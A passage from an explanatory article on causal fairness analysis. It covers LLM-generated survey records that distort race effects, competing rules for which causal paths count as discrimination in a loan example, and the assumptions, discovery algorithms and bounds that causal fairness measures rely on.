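| Diabetes | Black and Hispanic people | 5.7 | 2.7 | −5.2 |
| Income below $50,000 | Women | 10.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The spurious effects for the first two outcomes come mostly from age. Black and Hispanic respondents were younger on average, and younger people use more marijuana but have less diabetes.

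Google's Gemma 3 27B changed the marijuana figures step by step:

| Supplied by Gemma | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Outcome | −1.8 | −1.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Mediators and outcome | 4.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Everything | −1.0 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In the survey, Black and Hispanic people were less likely to use marijuana than white people of the same age, sex, education and income. In the stories for which Gemma supplied education, income and marijuana use, they were more likely to use it. The largest shift in the direct effect, 6.1 points, came from replacing the mediators, education and income. Although the direct path bypasses them, Gemma's association between race and marijuana use varied with education and income, so a different mix of the two changed the average association.

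Plečko describes the result as a stereotyped belief that minorities use more marijuana. The evidence is in the third row, where the direct effect is 4.3 points with a margin of error of 2.9. When Gemma supplied everything, the direct effect was −1.0 with a margin of 8.3, which is compatible with a stereotype, no stereotype, or the real pattern. Attributing the 6.1 points to the mediators also assumes that Gemma applies the same rule for marijuana use whether the prompt states a person's income or Gemma makes it up, and a language model may not be that consistent.

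Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B reversed the sign of two effects for diabetes. The direct effect went from 5.7 to −1.8 points and the indirect effect from 2.7 to −6.3, and both final values are statistically significant. Replacing the outcome mechanism alone brought the direct effect close to zero. Most of the change in the indirect effect came later, with 3.3 points from replacing the mediators and 6.2 from replacing group and confounders. In total, Black and Hispanic people had diabetes about 3 points more often than white people in the survey, but about 10 points less often in Qwen's fully generated records. Someone who used such records to plan health services would wrongly conclude that white people had the greater need for diabetes care.

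Across all outcomes and stages, there are 27 effects for each model. The models reversed between 7% and 44% of them and amplified between 15% and 44%, and most of the remaining effects had the right sign but were too small. These totals are weaker evidence than the individual cases. Plečko presents them as shares of the effects that disadvantage the protected group, but the percentages work out only with a total of 27, which includes effects that advantage the group. The tally also ignores statistical uncertainty, and three of the nine real effects are indistinguishable from zero, so a "reversal" of one of them may be noise.

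Models from the same developer were no more alike in their effects than chance would predict. The two most similar models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different developers, Meta and Mistral. An audit of one model therefore can't replace an audit of another from the same developer, although with only ten models the test could easily have missed a moderate similarity between models that share a developer.

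A follow-up, *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, uses the decomposition to remove chosen effects from generated text. The method fits a statistical model to survey data and alters the data to remove the unwanted effects. It then draws a record from the altered data and prompts a language model to write a story with exactly those attributes. The user can choose to preserve some effects, such as the effect of sex on salary through education.

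Tests of this method used four language models, three surveys and one artificial population. With all three kinds of effect removed, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. This is good evidence that the method controls what the stories contain. It does not show that the language models lost their associations between group and outcome, because the attributes came from the statistical procedure and the models only wrote them up.

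## Deciding which causal paths count as discrimination

A decomposition can show that 10 points of a gap come from the direct path and 6 from differences in qualifications, but it cannot show which of those points are unjust. Deciding this requires a separate judgement about each path, and researchers have proposed several rules for making it.

A loan example makes the rules easier to compare. The diagram comes from *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, and the numbers are invented:

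- race → loan
- race → zip code → loan
- race → income → loan

A bank approves 20% of applicants who have a low income and live in a less favoured zip code. A high income adds 40 percentage points to the chance of approval, and a favoured zip code adds 20. The bank ignores race itself.

| | Comparison group | Protected group | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 60% | 35% | 0.25 × 40 = 10 points |
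| Favoured zip code | 80% | 30% | 0.50 × 20 = 10 points |
| Approved | 60% | 40% | 20 points in total |

Nothing in the diagram influences race, so the gap has no spurious part.

### Direct and total effects

The narrowest rule forbids only a direct effect. The bank passes because it treats applicants with the same income and zip code alike, but any bank that redlines without looking at race would pass too. A much broader rule forbids any total effect, and the bank fails it by 20 points.

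The bank could pass the broader rule by making a direct effect cancel the indirect ones. Suppose it adds 20 points to every protected applicant's chance, which brings both groups' approval rates to 60%. The effects cancel on average, but some protected applicants have a better chance than they would have had in the comparison group, and others have a worse one. Those with a high income and a favoured zip code are certain to get a loan, but would have had an 80% chance in the comparison group. Those with neither advantage have a 40% chance, but would have had about 50%, because some of them would have earned more or lived elsewhere. These figures assume that belonging to the comparison group would not have made anyone's income or zip code worse.

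### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a rule that applies to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For someone in group x with recorded characteristics v, this means that

P(Y(x) = y | x, v) = P(Y(x′) = y | x, v)

for every outcome y and every other group x′. The person's income and zip code change along with their group, as they do in a total effect, but the equation has to hold for every kind of applicant.

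A decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not influence. In the loan diagram, race influences both income and zip code, so the bank can't use either one unadjusted. It could still use the part of income that race does not explain. If belonging to the protected group lowers each member's income by $10,000, the bank would have to treat a protected applicant who earns $45,000 like a comparison applicant who earns $55,000.

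Ignoring race does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race therefore overcharges that group. If the insurer adds race to a linear model, the model subtracts the part of the preference for red cars that race explains, and the premium depends only on how aggressively people drive.

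They also tried the rule on predictions of first-year grades for 21,790 American law students. They considered the students' earlier grades and entrance exam scores biased by race and sex, so they estimated a hidden variable, "knowledge", and based the predictions on that. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with all the data, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.929 for the one based on knowledge. The loss of accuracy is fairly small, and some of it is intended, because Kusner and colleagues think the first-year grades are biased too. However, their model assumes that knowledge is unrelated to race and sex, which is false if students of some races went to worse schools and learned less there.

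Counterfactual fairness also allows spurious paths. Kusner and colleagues would rule out some of them by protecting the causes of a protected characteristic, such as the race of a person's mother, as well as the characteristic itself.

### Resolving and proxy variables

Many people would accept income as a reason to refuse a loan. Under the rule against unresolved discrimination, an analyst can label income a resolving variable, which leaves only the paths that don't pass through income suspect. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical viewpoint because it treats every path as a problem until someone justifies it. The bank still breaks this rule because of the path through zip code.

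They contrast this with a "benevolent" viewpoint, which accepts every path except those through a proxy. A proxy is a variable that group membership influences and that should not affect the decision, such as a name or, here, a zip code. The two viewpoints differ most on variables that nobody has labelled. For example, if the bank starts using applicants' shopping habits, the sceptical viewpoint forbids it but the benevolent one permits it.

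A decision is free of proxy discrimination if changing the proxy from outside would make no difference:

P(decision | do(proxy = p)) = P(decision | do(proxy = p′))

Deleting the proxy from the data may not achieve this. Suppose that living in a favoured zip code raises a person's income by $5,000, and the bank adds one point to a credit score for every $1,000 of income. Even without zip code in the formula, residents of favoured areas still get five extra points, so the bank would have to subtract five points from their scores.

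Other authors use the term "proxy discrimination" differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) found definitions based on statistical association, causal effects and intentions, and concluded that the term has no single clear meaning.

### Path-specific effects

A path-specific effect is how much the outcome would change if someone's group changed along chosen paths only. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* separately measures the effect along the direct path and the effect along all paths that contain at least one "redlining attribute", a variable that the decision-maker cannot justify using. Either effect counts as discrimination if it is above a threshold, such as 5 percentage points. In the loan example, the direct effect is zero. If protected applicants had the comparison group's zip codes but kept their own incomes, their approval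 rate would rise from 40% to 50%, so the bank discriminates indirectly.

The paper applies this to two census datasets, with marital status as the redlining attribute. In the Adult data, the direct effect of sex on having a high income was 2.5 points and the effect through marital status was 17.5. In the Dutch data, where the outcome was occupation, the direct effect was 22.0 points and the effect through marital status was 0.1. The paper therefore reports indirect discrimination in the first dataset and direct discrimination in the second. But an analyst who accepted marital status as a legitimate explanation would find no discrimination above the threshold in the Adult data.

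Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". In their example, a construction firm may reject more women than men because of a strength test, but not because of how many children the applicants have. For an accounting job, the strength test would be discriminatory too. Nabi and Shpitser also let the analyst set a range of tolerable effects instead of requiring no effect. In criminal records from Florida, they treated prior convictions as a legitimate predictor of reoffending and estimated the direct effect of race at an odds ratio of 1.3. Constraining this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered predictive accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%.

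Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this approach into a rule for individuals. A decision about a person is fair if changing the person's group along only the unfair paths would not have changed the decision. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that if every path counts as unfair, the rule becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness.

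The table applies these rules to four banks that all fit the loan diagram. The first is the bank above, and the second adds 20 percentage points to that bank's approval rates for protected applicants. The third ignores zip code and approves 70% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of the rest. The fourth uses the third bank's rates but subtracts 10 percentage points for protected applicants.

| Rule | Income and zip code | Income and zip code, bonus | Income only | Income only, penalty |
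|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No total effect | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Counterfactual fairness | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No effect except through income | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No proxy discrimination by zip code | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The fourth bank openly penalises protected applicants, yet it passes the proxy rule. The rule would detect this discrimination only if the analyst also labelled as a proxy whatever the bank uses to learn an applicant's race, such as a name or a photograph.

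### Business-necessity sets

The rules so far put no limit on the effect of a permitted path. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show how this can allow discrimination through a permitted variable. Suppose a loan clerk sets interest rates by salary and race and ignores zip code, and a company then trains a model on the clerk's decisions without the race data. If the correlation between race and zip code is 0.6, and both are measured in standard deviations, the model gives zip code 60% of the weight that the clerk gave to race. If zip code counts as a legitimate variable, a check of the forbidden paths will miss this. Grabowicz and colleagues propose limiting each legitimate variable to the influence it has in a model that includes race, which for zip code is zero.

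Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, set a different limit. The analyst marks each path with a 1 if it falls under business necessity (the legal defence for requirements that a business really needs) and with a 0 if it does not. An algorithm's predictions then have to meet these conditions:

- Along a path marked 0, group has no effect on the prediction.
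- Along a path marked 1, group has the same effect on the prediction as on the actual outcome.

If lower incomes make protected applicants 6 percentage points less likely to repay, a bank's predictions of repayment may differ by 6 points because of income, but not by 10.

The marks also help with a well-known conflict between statistical parity and predictive parity. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups. Predictive parity requires people with the same prediction to have the same actual outcomes on average, whatever their group. An algorithm can't achieve both if the groups' actual outcomes differ. Marking every path 0 leads to statistical parity, marking every path 1 leads to predictive parity, and mixing the marks gives something in between.

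Plečko and Bareinboim tested the COMPAS predictions of reoffending in this way. Positive numbers are percentage points that raise the rate for non-white people:

| Path | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Indirect, through criminal record and charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that permits only the path through age and sex. COMPAS passes on that path, because 3.8 is not significantly different from 3.2, but fails on the other two. If the court also permitted the use of criminal records, the unjustified part of the indirect effect would shrink from 7.7 points to the excess of 2.7. They acknowledge that their choice of permitted paths was arbitrary.

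The condition for permitted paths also relies on an accurate record of the actual outcome. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrests. Police make more arrests where there are more police, so the records exaggerate crime in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Predictions that matched those records would repeat the exaggeration and still meet the condition.

### Relevant variables with an unjust history

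The hardest cases involve a mediator that matters for the decision but also reflects earlier injustice. Suppose that people in favoured zip codes have better jobs nearby, which raises their chance of a high income by 20 points. This adds a path to the loan diagram:

- race → zip code → income → loan

The groups' 50-point difference in zip codes now explains 10 of the 25 points by which they differ in high incomes. It therefore explains 4 of the 10 points of the approval gap that come through income. The approval rates are the same as before, but the measured amount of discrimination depends on how the analyst classifies the new path:

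| Paths that count as discrimination | Measured discrimination |
|---|---|
| Direct path only | 0 points |
| All paths that avoid income | 10 points |
| All paths through zip code | 14 points |
| All paths | 20 points |

The middle rows differ even though both treat income as legitimate and zip code as illegitimate. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* permits any path that contains at least one business-necessity variable, so it permits the new path, which includes income. The 2016 framework that supplied the loan diagram forbids any path that contains at least one redlining attribute, so it forbids the same path because it also includes zip code. The analyst therefore has to label the variables and also choose a rule for paths that contain both kinds.

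An effect like the 10 points in the second row can also be impossible to calculate from real data, because the calculation requires an applicant's zip code to change for the bank's decision but stay the same for their income. The invented example avoids this problem because its effects simply add together. When such an effect can't be calculated, the 2016 framework deletes arrows from the model before removing the discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser object that the altered model no longer describes the world. They suggest measuring a larger set of paths instead, which gives an upper limit if all the effects point in the same direction. In the example, that limit would be the 14 points for all paths through zip code.

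The main argument for permitting the new path is that income affects whether people can repay, whatever made their income high or low. An applicant whose low pay results from segregation will struggle with the monthly payments as much as anyone else on that pay, and may end up worse off with the loan than without it. The argument is stronger if people chose the mediator themselves. Kusner and colleagues accept department choice at Berkeley as a legitimate influence on admission if it was under the applicants' control.

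The argument for excluding the path is that the same injustice would otherwise harm people twice, first through a lower income and then through a refused loan. Kusner and colleagues make a similar point about defaults. Someone rejected by a prejudiced employer may default because they have no job. The default is real, but a bank that relies on it passes on the employer's prejudice. They also argue that lending more to women who own businesses could increase the number of successful ones, and so weaken the prejudice that holds them back.

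But social pressure may influence such choices, and *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) counts the path through department as unfair in that case. In the simplified model of Berkeley with no direct effect, counting that path as unfair changes the measured discrimination from zero to the whole 14-point gap.

Which argument is stronger depends on the purpose of the decision. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on educational testing, treats the permissibility of a path as depending partly on how the test is used. If a school uses a mathematics test to find pupils who need extra lessons, the scores should reflect any learning lost to bad teaching. If it uses the same test to look for talent, that lost learning makes the scores misleading. For a loan, the ability to repay matters in either case, so excluding income altogether is hard to defend. But that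 doesn't make the contested 4 points harmless, and an analyst can report them separately instead of including them in either total.

### Permitting part of a path

Some methods correct a mediator instead of accepting or rejecting it. Chiappa and Gillam's method removes only the part that comes from an unfair path. If belonging to the protected group lowers income by $10,000, and $4,000 of this comes from segregation, the bank would count each protected applicant's income as $4,000 higher. This keeps the differences between individuals, which Nabi and Shpitser's method partly loses by averaging over the mediator. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) describes the same correction for a rejected college applicant, in which the analyst adjusts the applicant's choice of department only if the path through it is unfair.

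The correction works best if the injustice affected the measurement. If interviewers underrate women, raising the women's scores makes them more accurate. The loan applicant, however, still has only $45,000 to make the payments from. Correcting the income compensates for the injustice but makes the prediction of repayment less accurate.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes testing whether a piece of information would still have predictive value in a world without structural injustice. A person's neighbourhood would probably fail as evidence of crime, because segregation and poor schools are part of the reason crime is concentrated in certain places. Video of a particular crime would pass, even though cameras record more crime in those places. By the same reasoning, income would pass as evidence about repayment, and zip code might not. The test gives a principled reason to treat income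 and zip code differently. But it permits the full use of income, so it does not settle who should bear the burden of low incomes that result from injustice.

A permitted difference can also grow when a bank or employer turns predictions into decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company whose records show that it hired 49% of women and 51% of men. An algorithm that knows only the applicants' sex gives them scores of 49% and 51%. With a cut-off at 50%, the company hires every man and no woman, which widens the gap from 2 points to 100. Their strong version of business necessity allows a permitted path to widen the gap, while their weak version allows only the original 2 points. A lottery that gave each applicant a chance equal to their score would meet the weak version, but in a more realistic case it would also turn away some of the best applicants.

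The distinction matters in the loan example because allowing a bank to use income does not by itself allow it to set any cut-off. Two banks could use the same accurate predictions of repayment and produce very different gaps between the groups, depending on how many applicants from each group fall just below their cut-offs.

*PopResume* (2026), a dataset for auditing AI systems that screen job applications, comes with separate measures of how group membership affects outcomes through job-relevant qualifications and through stand-ins for group membership. These two sets of variables may influence each other, so the result can depend on which set the analyst changes first. The measures therefore average over both orders.

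*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) deals with protected characteristics such as age, which have too many values to compare in pairs. It measures how much a prediction changes when a person is slightly older. The change must be zero along a forbidden path and match the change in the actual outcome along a permitted path. Sometimes no algorithm can meet both requirements, for example when every arrow of a forbidden path also belongs to a permitted one. Its method then lets the user choose a compromise between removing the forbidden effect and preserving the permitted one.

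## What the causal measures assume

Sorting paths into permitted and forbidden helps only if an analyst can measure the effects along them. To calculate these effects from records, the analyst needs a correct causal diagram, no hidden common causes beyond those the diagram allows for, and members of both groups with every combination of the recorded characteristics. The hiring example can show what goes wrong when these conditions fail. Its 20-point gap in hiring rates consisted of 4 spurious points, 6 indirect points and a 10-point direct penalty for minority applicants.

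### When a condition fails

Even the simple sorting of variables that the standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim requires has to be correct. An analyst who mistook the certificate for a confounder would find a spurious effect of 10 points and no indirect effect. The direct effect would still be 10 points, because the calculation compares applicants of the same age and certificate status either way. But adjusting for something that the decision influences may distort the estimate of the direct effect, as in the earlier example, where adjusting for union membership changed its sign.

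Hidden common causes can distort the direct effect too. If the file did not record age, omitted-variable bias would make the 10-point penalty look like 14. A hidden cause of both the mediator and the decision has a stranger result. Suppose that an employer hires 80% of motivated applicants and 20% of the rest, and ignores both group and certificate. Half of each group is motivated. In the majority, all 50 motivated applicants and 30 of the other 50 hold the certificate. In the minority, 30 of the 50 motivated applicants and 10 of the others hold it. The file does not record motivation, so the analyst sees only this:

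| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| With certificate: hired | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Without certificate: hired | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All: hired | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The true direct and indirect effects are both zero, but the decomposition gives a direct effect of 15 points in the minority's favour and an indirect effect of 15 points against it. Minority applicants find the certificate harder to get, so they are more often motivated than majority applicants with the same certificate status. An analyst would conclude that two real effects cancel, as in the example of the two departments, and could not tell from the table that this is wrong.

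Even assigning people to groups at random would not help, because motivation would still influence who gets the certificate. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that there are no such hidden causes, and calls this assumption "sequential ignorability". It also assumes consistency, which means that placing people in the group they already belong to would change nothing.

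Their remaining condition is overlap. Suppose that 20 of 100 minority applicants hold a foreign certificate that no majority applicant has, and the employer hires 8 of them. The other 80 are hired at a rate 10 points lower than similar majority applicants. The rate at which the employer would have hired majority applicants with the foreign certificate is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the direct effect for the whole group could be anything from zero to −20 points. A regression would still produce a single number by assuming that the pattern for other certificates also holds for foreign ones.

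### Learning the diagram from data

An analyst can get the diagram from experts or infer it from the data with an algorithm, which is called causal discovery. According to *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), slight differences between diagrams can lead to very different fairness estimates, and combining causal discovery with expert knowledge is more reliable than using data alone.

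The discrimination study by Bonchi and colleagues combines the two. Its method works like this:

1. Turn each value in the file into a yes-or-no variable, such as "sex = female" or "income = low". The Adult census data produce 92 of these.
2. Put the characteristics in time order. For Adult, the order is age, race, sex and native country, then education, marital status and relationship, then occupation and type of employer, and finally income. No arrow may point backwards in time.
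3. Draw an arrow from u to v only if u raises the probability of v, so that P(v | u) > P(v | not u).
4. Remove arrows that add too little. The program looks for the set of arrows with the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) minus ½ log(s) for each parameter, where s is the number of records.
5. Give each remaining arrow the weight P(v | u) − P(v | not u).

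The program then scores a group by taking many random walks through the network. Each walk starts at the group and follows arrows, with heavier arrows more likely to be followed, until it reaches the favourable or the unfavourable outcome. The discrimination score is the share of walks that reach the unfavourable outcome first. In Adult, it is 0.98 for women and 0 for men. The share of those walks that pass through a legitimate characteristic measures how much of the discrimination is "explainable". For women, 31% of the walks to a low income pass through the occupation category "other service".

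When only one arrow is available, a walk always takes it, however weak it is. A group whose single arrow raises its risk of rejection by one percentage point would therefore score 1, the same as a group that the employer never hires. This makes the score a poor measure of the size of a disadvantage, although Bonchi and colleagues count it as a strength that the scores are "almost binary".

The weights in step 5 are risk differences, and step 3 deletes every arrow whose risk difference is not positive, so the method can miss the same discrimination that the plain gap misses. In the example of the two departments, women and men had the same overall admission rate, so step 3 rules out an arrow from "female" to "rejected". The only route left runs from "female" through the easy department to "admitted". Women would get a discrimination score of 0, which indicates complete favouritism, although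 both departments admitted them at lower rates than men.

Bonchi and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct network if the data are unlimited, the time order is correct and complete, and errors in the data are random. The proof also assumes that an effect occurs only when all its causes are present. That rarely fits decisions about people, since an employer may reject one applicant for lack of experience and another for lack of a certificate. Without this assumption, their guarantee covers only the arrows from causes that raise the overall probability of their effects.

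### Where the network and the risk difference disagree

Bonchi and colleagues give three examples in which their method and earlier ones reach different conclusions. In the German credit data, they report a risk difference of 0.244 between foreign workers and other customers, but "foreign worker" has no arrows in their network. They conclude that there is no sign of discrimination. They also call foreign workers a not very significant group because it includes 963 of the 1,000 customers.

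That leaves very few people to compare them with. The paper's table lists 32, but its rows and columns do not add up. It gives 298 foreign workers with bad credit and 667 with good credit, which makes 965, but prints a total of 968. Bantilan (2018), in *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, counted 963 foreign workers and 37 others in the same data and found a risk difference of 0.199, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.049 to 0.349. These figures imply that 296 of the 963 and 4 of the 37 had bad credit.

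With so few people, the pruning step could easily remove a real connection. If bad credit had no other causes in the network, an arrow from "foreign worker" would improve the log-likelihood by 4.0 at a penalty of 3.5, so pruning would narrowly keep it. If bad credit already had one other cause, the penalty would be 6.9, and pruning would probably remove the arrow. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the improvement would be 40 and the penalty at most 9.2. The arrow may therefore be missing only because the dataset is too small.

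A more basic problem is that the documentation for the popular version of the data reverses the foreign-worker codes, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The 963 people labelled "foreign workers" are therefore not foreign workers, and the actual foreign workers had bad credit less often. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, explains that the outcome is whether customers kept to their loan contracts. Everyone in the file got a loan, so neither method could have shown that the bank refused loans unfairly. The sample also contains a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had, which distorts the risk difference but not the odds ratio.

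The sex column is also unreliable. The corrected documentation shows that the same code covers non-single women and single men, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from the file. This undermines both Bantilan's finding that women had bad credit more often than men by 7.5 points and Bonchi and colleagues' score of 0.294, which marks the same women as favoured.

In the second example, the network shows strong discrimination against black people in the Adult data, with a score of 0.994. Bonchi and colleagues write that earlier methods fail to discover this when they only consider patterns covering more than 10% of the records. Black people make up 9.6% of the records, so such a search excludes them. The risk difference is still clear, since 88% of black people and 75% of others had low incomes, a difference of 0.13. The results differ because of a search setting, so the example does not show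 an advantage of causal over correlational measures.

In the third example, Berkeley, the network connects "female" to rejection only through departments C to F, so the explainable share is 1, while the plain risk difference is 0.133. (These figures include the misprinted count of 520 men in department B.) The result agrees with the usual explanation, but the method could not have found women's 20-point lead in department A as a direct effect. Women's overall admission rate was lower than men's, so step 3 excludes an arrow from "female" to "admitted".

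### Other algorithms, other diagrams

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, applied three standard discovery algorithms to the Adult data. The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. Greedy equivalence search (GES), which looks for the diagram with the best score, found a direct arrow from sex to income but no causal path from race. Fast causal inference (FCI), which allows for hidden common causes, confirmed only a path from marital status. No path from a protected characteristic to income appeared with a settled direction in all three diagrams.

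This casts doubt on the near-certain score for race in Bonchi and colleagues' network, but it does not show that race has no effect on income. As Zanna and colleagues stress, whether an arrow is missing from a learned diagram depends on the recorded variables and the algorithm. Bonchi and colleagues also had the advantage of a time order, which rules out absurd arrows, such as one from income to race, but cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

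A comparison with a benchmark diagram shows how much discovery algorithms can miss. In a study of heart failure, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) checked four of them against a diagram with 27 connections, ignoring the direction of the arrows:

| Algorithm | Connections found | False connections |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 of 27 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 of 27 | 4 |
| GES | 6 of 27 | 1 |
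| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 of 27 | 3 |

The direct, indirect and spurious effects under the FCI diagram differed from those under the benchmark. The benchmark may contain errors, but FCI missed most of the benchmark's connections, so a path's absence from the FCI diagram is poor evidence that the path does not exist.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério et al., 2026) accounts for uncertainty about the causal diagram by repeating causal discovery on many random resamples of the data and calculating fairness under each resulting diagram that fits what experts know. The spread of the results shows how much the fairness estimate depends on the diagram. The method assumes there are no hidden variables, so the spread does not include error from them.

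### Ranges instead of single numbers

If there may be hidden common causes, the data often fit a range of effects. Calculating this range is called partial identification. In the hiring file, the employer hired 40% of minority applicants, but nobody observed how many of them it would have hired had they belonged to the majority. With no limit on hidden causes, that rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the effect of belonging to the minority could be anything from +40 to −60 points. This range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, and narrowing it requires assumptions.

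Sensitivity analysis makes such an assumption explicit by limiting how strong a hidden cause can be. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds of this kind for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The upper bound of the spurious effect, for instance, is:

P⁺(Y(x0) | x1) − P(Y | x0)

P⁺ is the highest rate at which the protected group could have received the outcome if its members had belonged to the comparison group, given the limit on hidden causes. In the hiring example, the estimate of this counterfactual rate was 56%. If hidden causes could put the rate anywhere from 52% to 62%, the spurious effect would lie between −8 and +2 points. Because the total gap is fixed at −20 points, the direct and indirect effects together would lie between −12 and −22 points.

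The analyst can also ask how strong a hidden trait would have to be to overturn the conclusion, as in the study of New York frisks. Among applicants of the same age and certificate status, a hidden trait could account for the whole 10-point penalty if it were 25 points less common in the minority and raised the chance of a job by 40 points, since 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. A trait that was 10 points less common and raised the chance by 20 points would account for only 2 of the 10. The employer would then have to name a trait strong enough to explain the penalty, which is more useful than arguing about whether some hidden trait might exist.

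### Bounds on a recidivism score

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, offer a method for calculating ranges when neither the diagram nor the hidden causes are fully known:

1. Use FCI to find the diagrams that fit the data.
2. Discard those that contradict what experts know.
3. For each remaining diagram, draw thousands of complete causal models that fit the data, including hidden variables, and calculate the effect in each.
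4. Pool the results and report the middle 95%.

Step 3 is possible because a hidden variable with a limited number of values can reproduce any pattern in the data. If it is linked to four yes-or-no variables, 17 values (2⁴ + 1) are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges included the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

Rho and colleagues then applied the method to the reoffending software COMPAS. The outcome was a risk score above 5 out of 10, and the recorded mediators or confounders were the number of prior offences and the severity of the charge. The table shows how much each kind of path contributes to the gap, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that the first group gets high scores more often:

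| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people and others | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men and women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The zeros in the row for race come from the diagram, not the data. The diagram has no causal path from race to the score, so the whole gap has to be spurious. The narrow range makes this result look the most precise, but it is only the plain gap with its sampling error. Plečko and Bareinboim had found both direct and indirect effects for the same software, using a different diagram and slightly different groups. When Rho and colleagues introduce their method, they give the example of a judge whose racial bias affects a defendant's criminal record. That would be an indirect path, which their final diagram excludes.

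They conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, a conclusion that follows from the diagram alone. They still consider the spurious effect unfair because the software might infer something like a defendant's zip code and use it against black people. This concern is reasonable, but they do not test it.

The wider ranges for age better reflect what the data can show. Being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 points, and the range for the spurious effect is 58 points wide, though the text of the paper gives 42. The range for another estimate of the direct effect, for people under 30, just includes zero. When Rho and colleagues looked only at under-30s with more than two prior offences, their estimates of counterfactual fairness suggested that being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score. So the direction of the effect depends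 on the measure and on which people it covers.

The data allow even wider ranges than these, which contain 95% of the sampled models. How often each model is sampled depends partly on starting assumptions that the data cannot correct. Reporting the lowest and highest sampled values would come closer to a true worst case. Rho and colleagues also used only one diagram for each comparison, although the method can combine several.

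### Bounds on harm to individuals

All these effects are averages, so they cannot show how many people lost out. In the hiring example, the employer hired 40% of minority applicants but would have hired 56% of them had they belonged to the majority. At least 16% of minority applicants therefore missed a job because of their group. The share could be as high as 56% if the employer rejected everyone it would have hired as a majority applicant and instead hired minority applicants it would otherwise have rejected. Even a randomised experiment could not narrow this range by itself, because nobody can observe the same person in both situations.

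Yan and colleagues calculate such bounds separately for direct and indirect harm. They narrow the bounds by calculating them within each group of similar people and then averaging. Direct and indirect harm need not add up to total harm. Suppose a policy directly harms half the population but helps them by the same amount through a mediator, and does the reverse to the other half. Nobody is worse off overall, so total harm is zero, but direct and indirect harm are each 50%.

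They illustrate the method with Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered housing vouchers to randomly chosen low-income families. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. With neighbourhood poverty as the mediator, these are the estimated shares of adults whose mental health got worse:

| Path | Estimated range | Range with sampling error |
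|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Indirect, through neighbourhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

Yan and colleagues infer that the vouchers harmed at least 27% of participants in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty, but their measure counts any worsening as harm, however slight. Also, although the experiment assigned vouchers at random, families partly chose where they moved, so a hidden trait could have influenced both their neighbourhood and their mental health. The range for harm through neighbourhood poverty is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

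### When a causal estimate adds information

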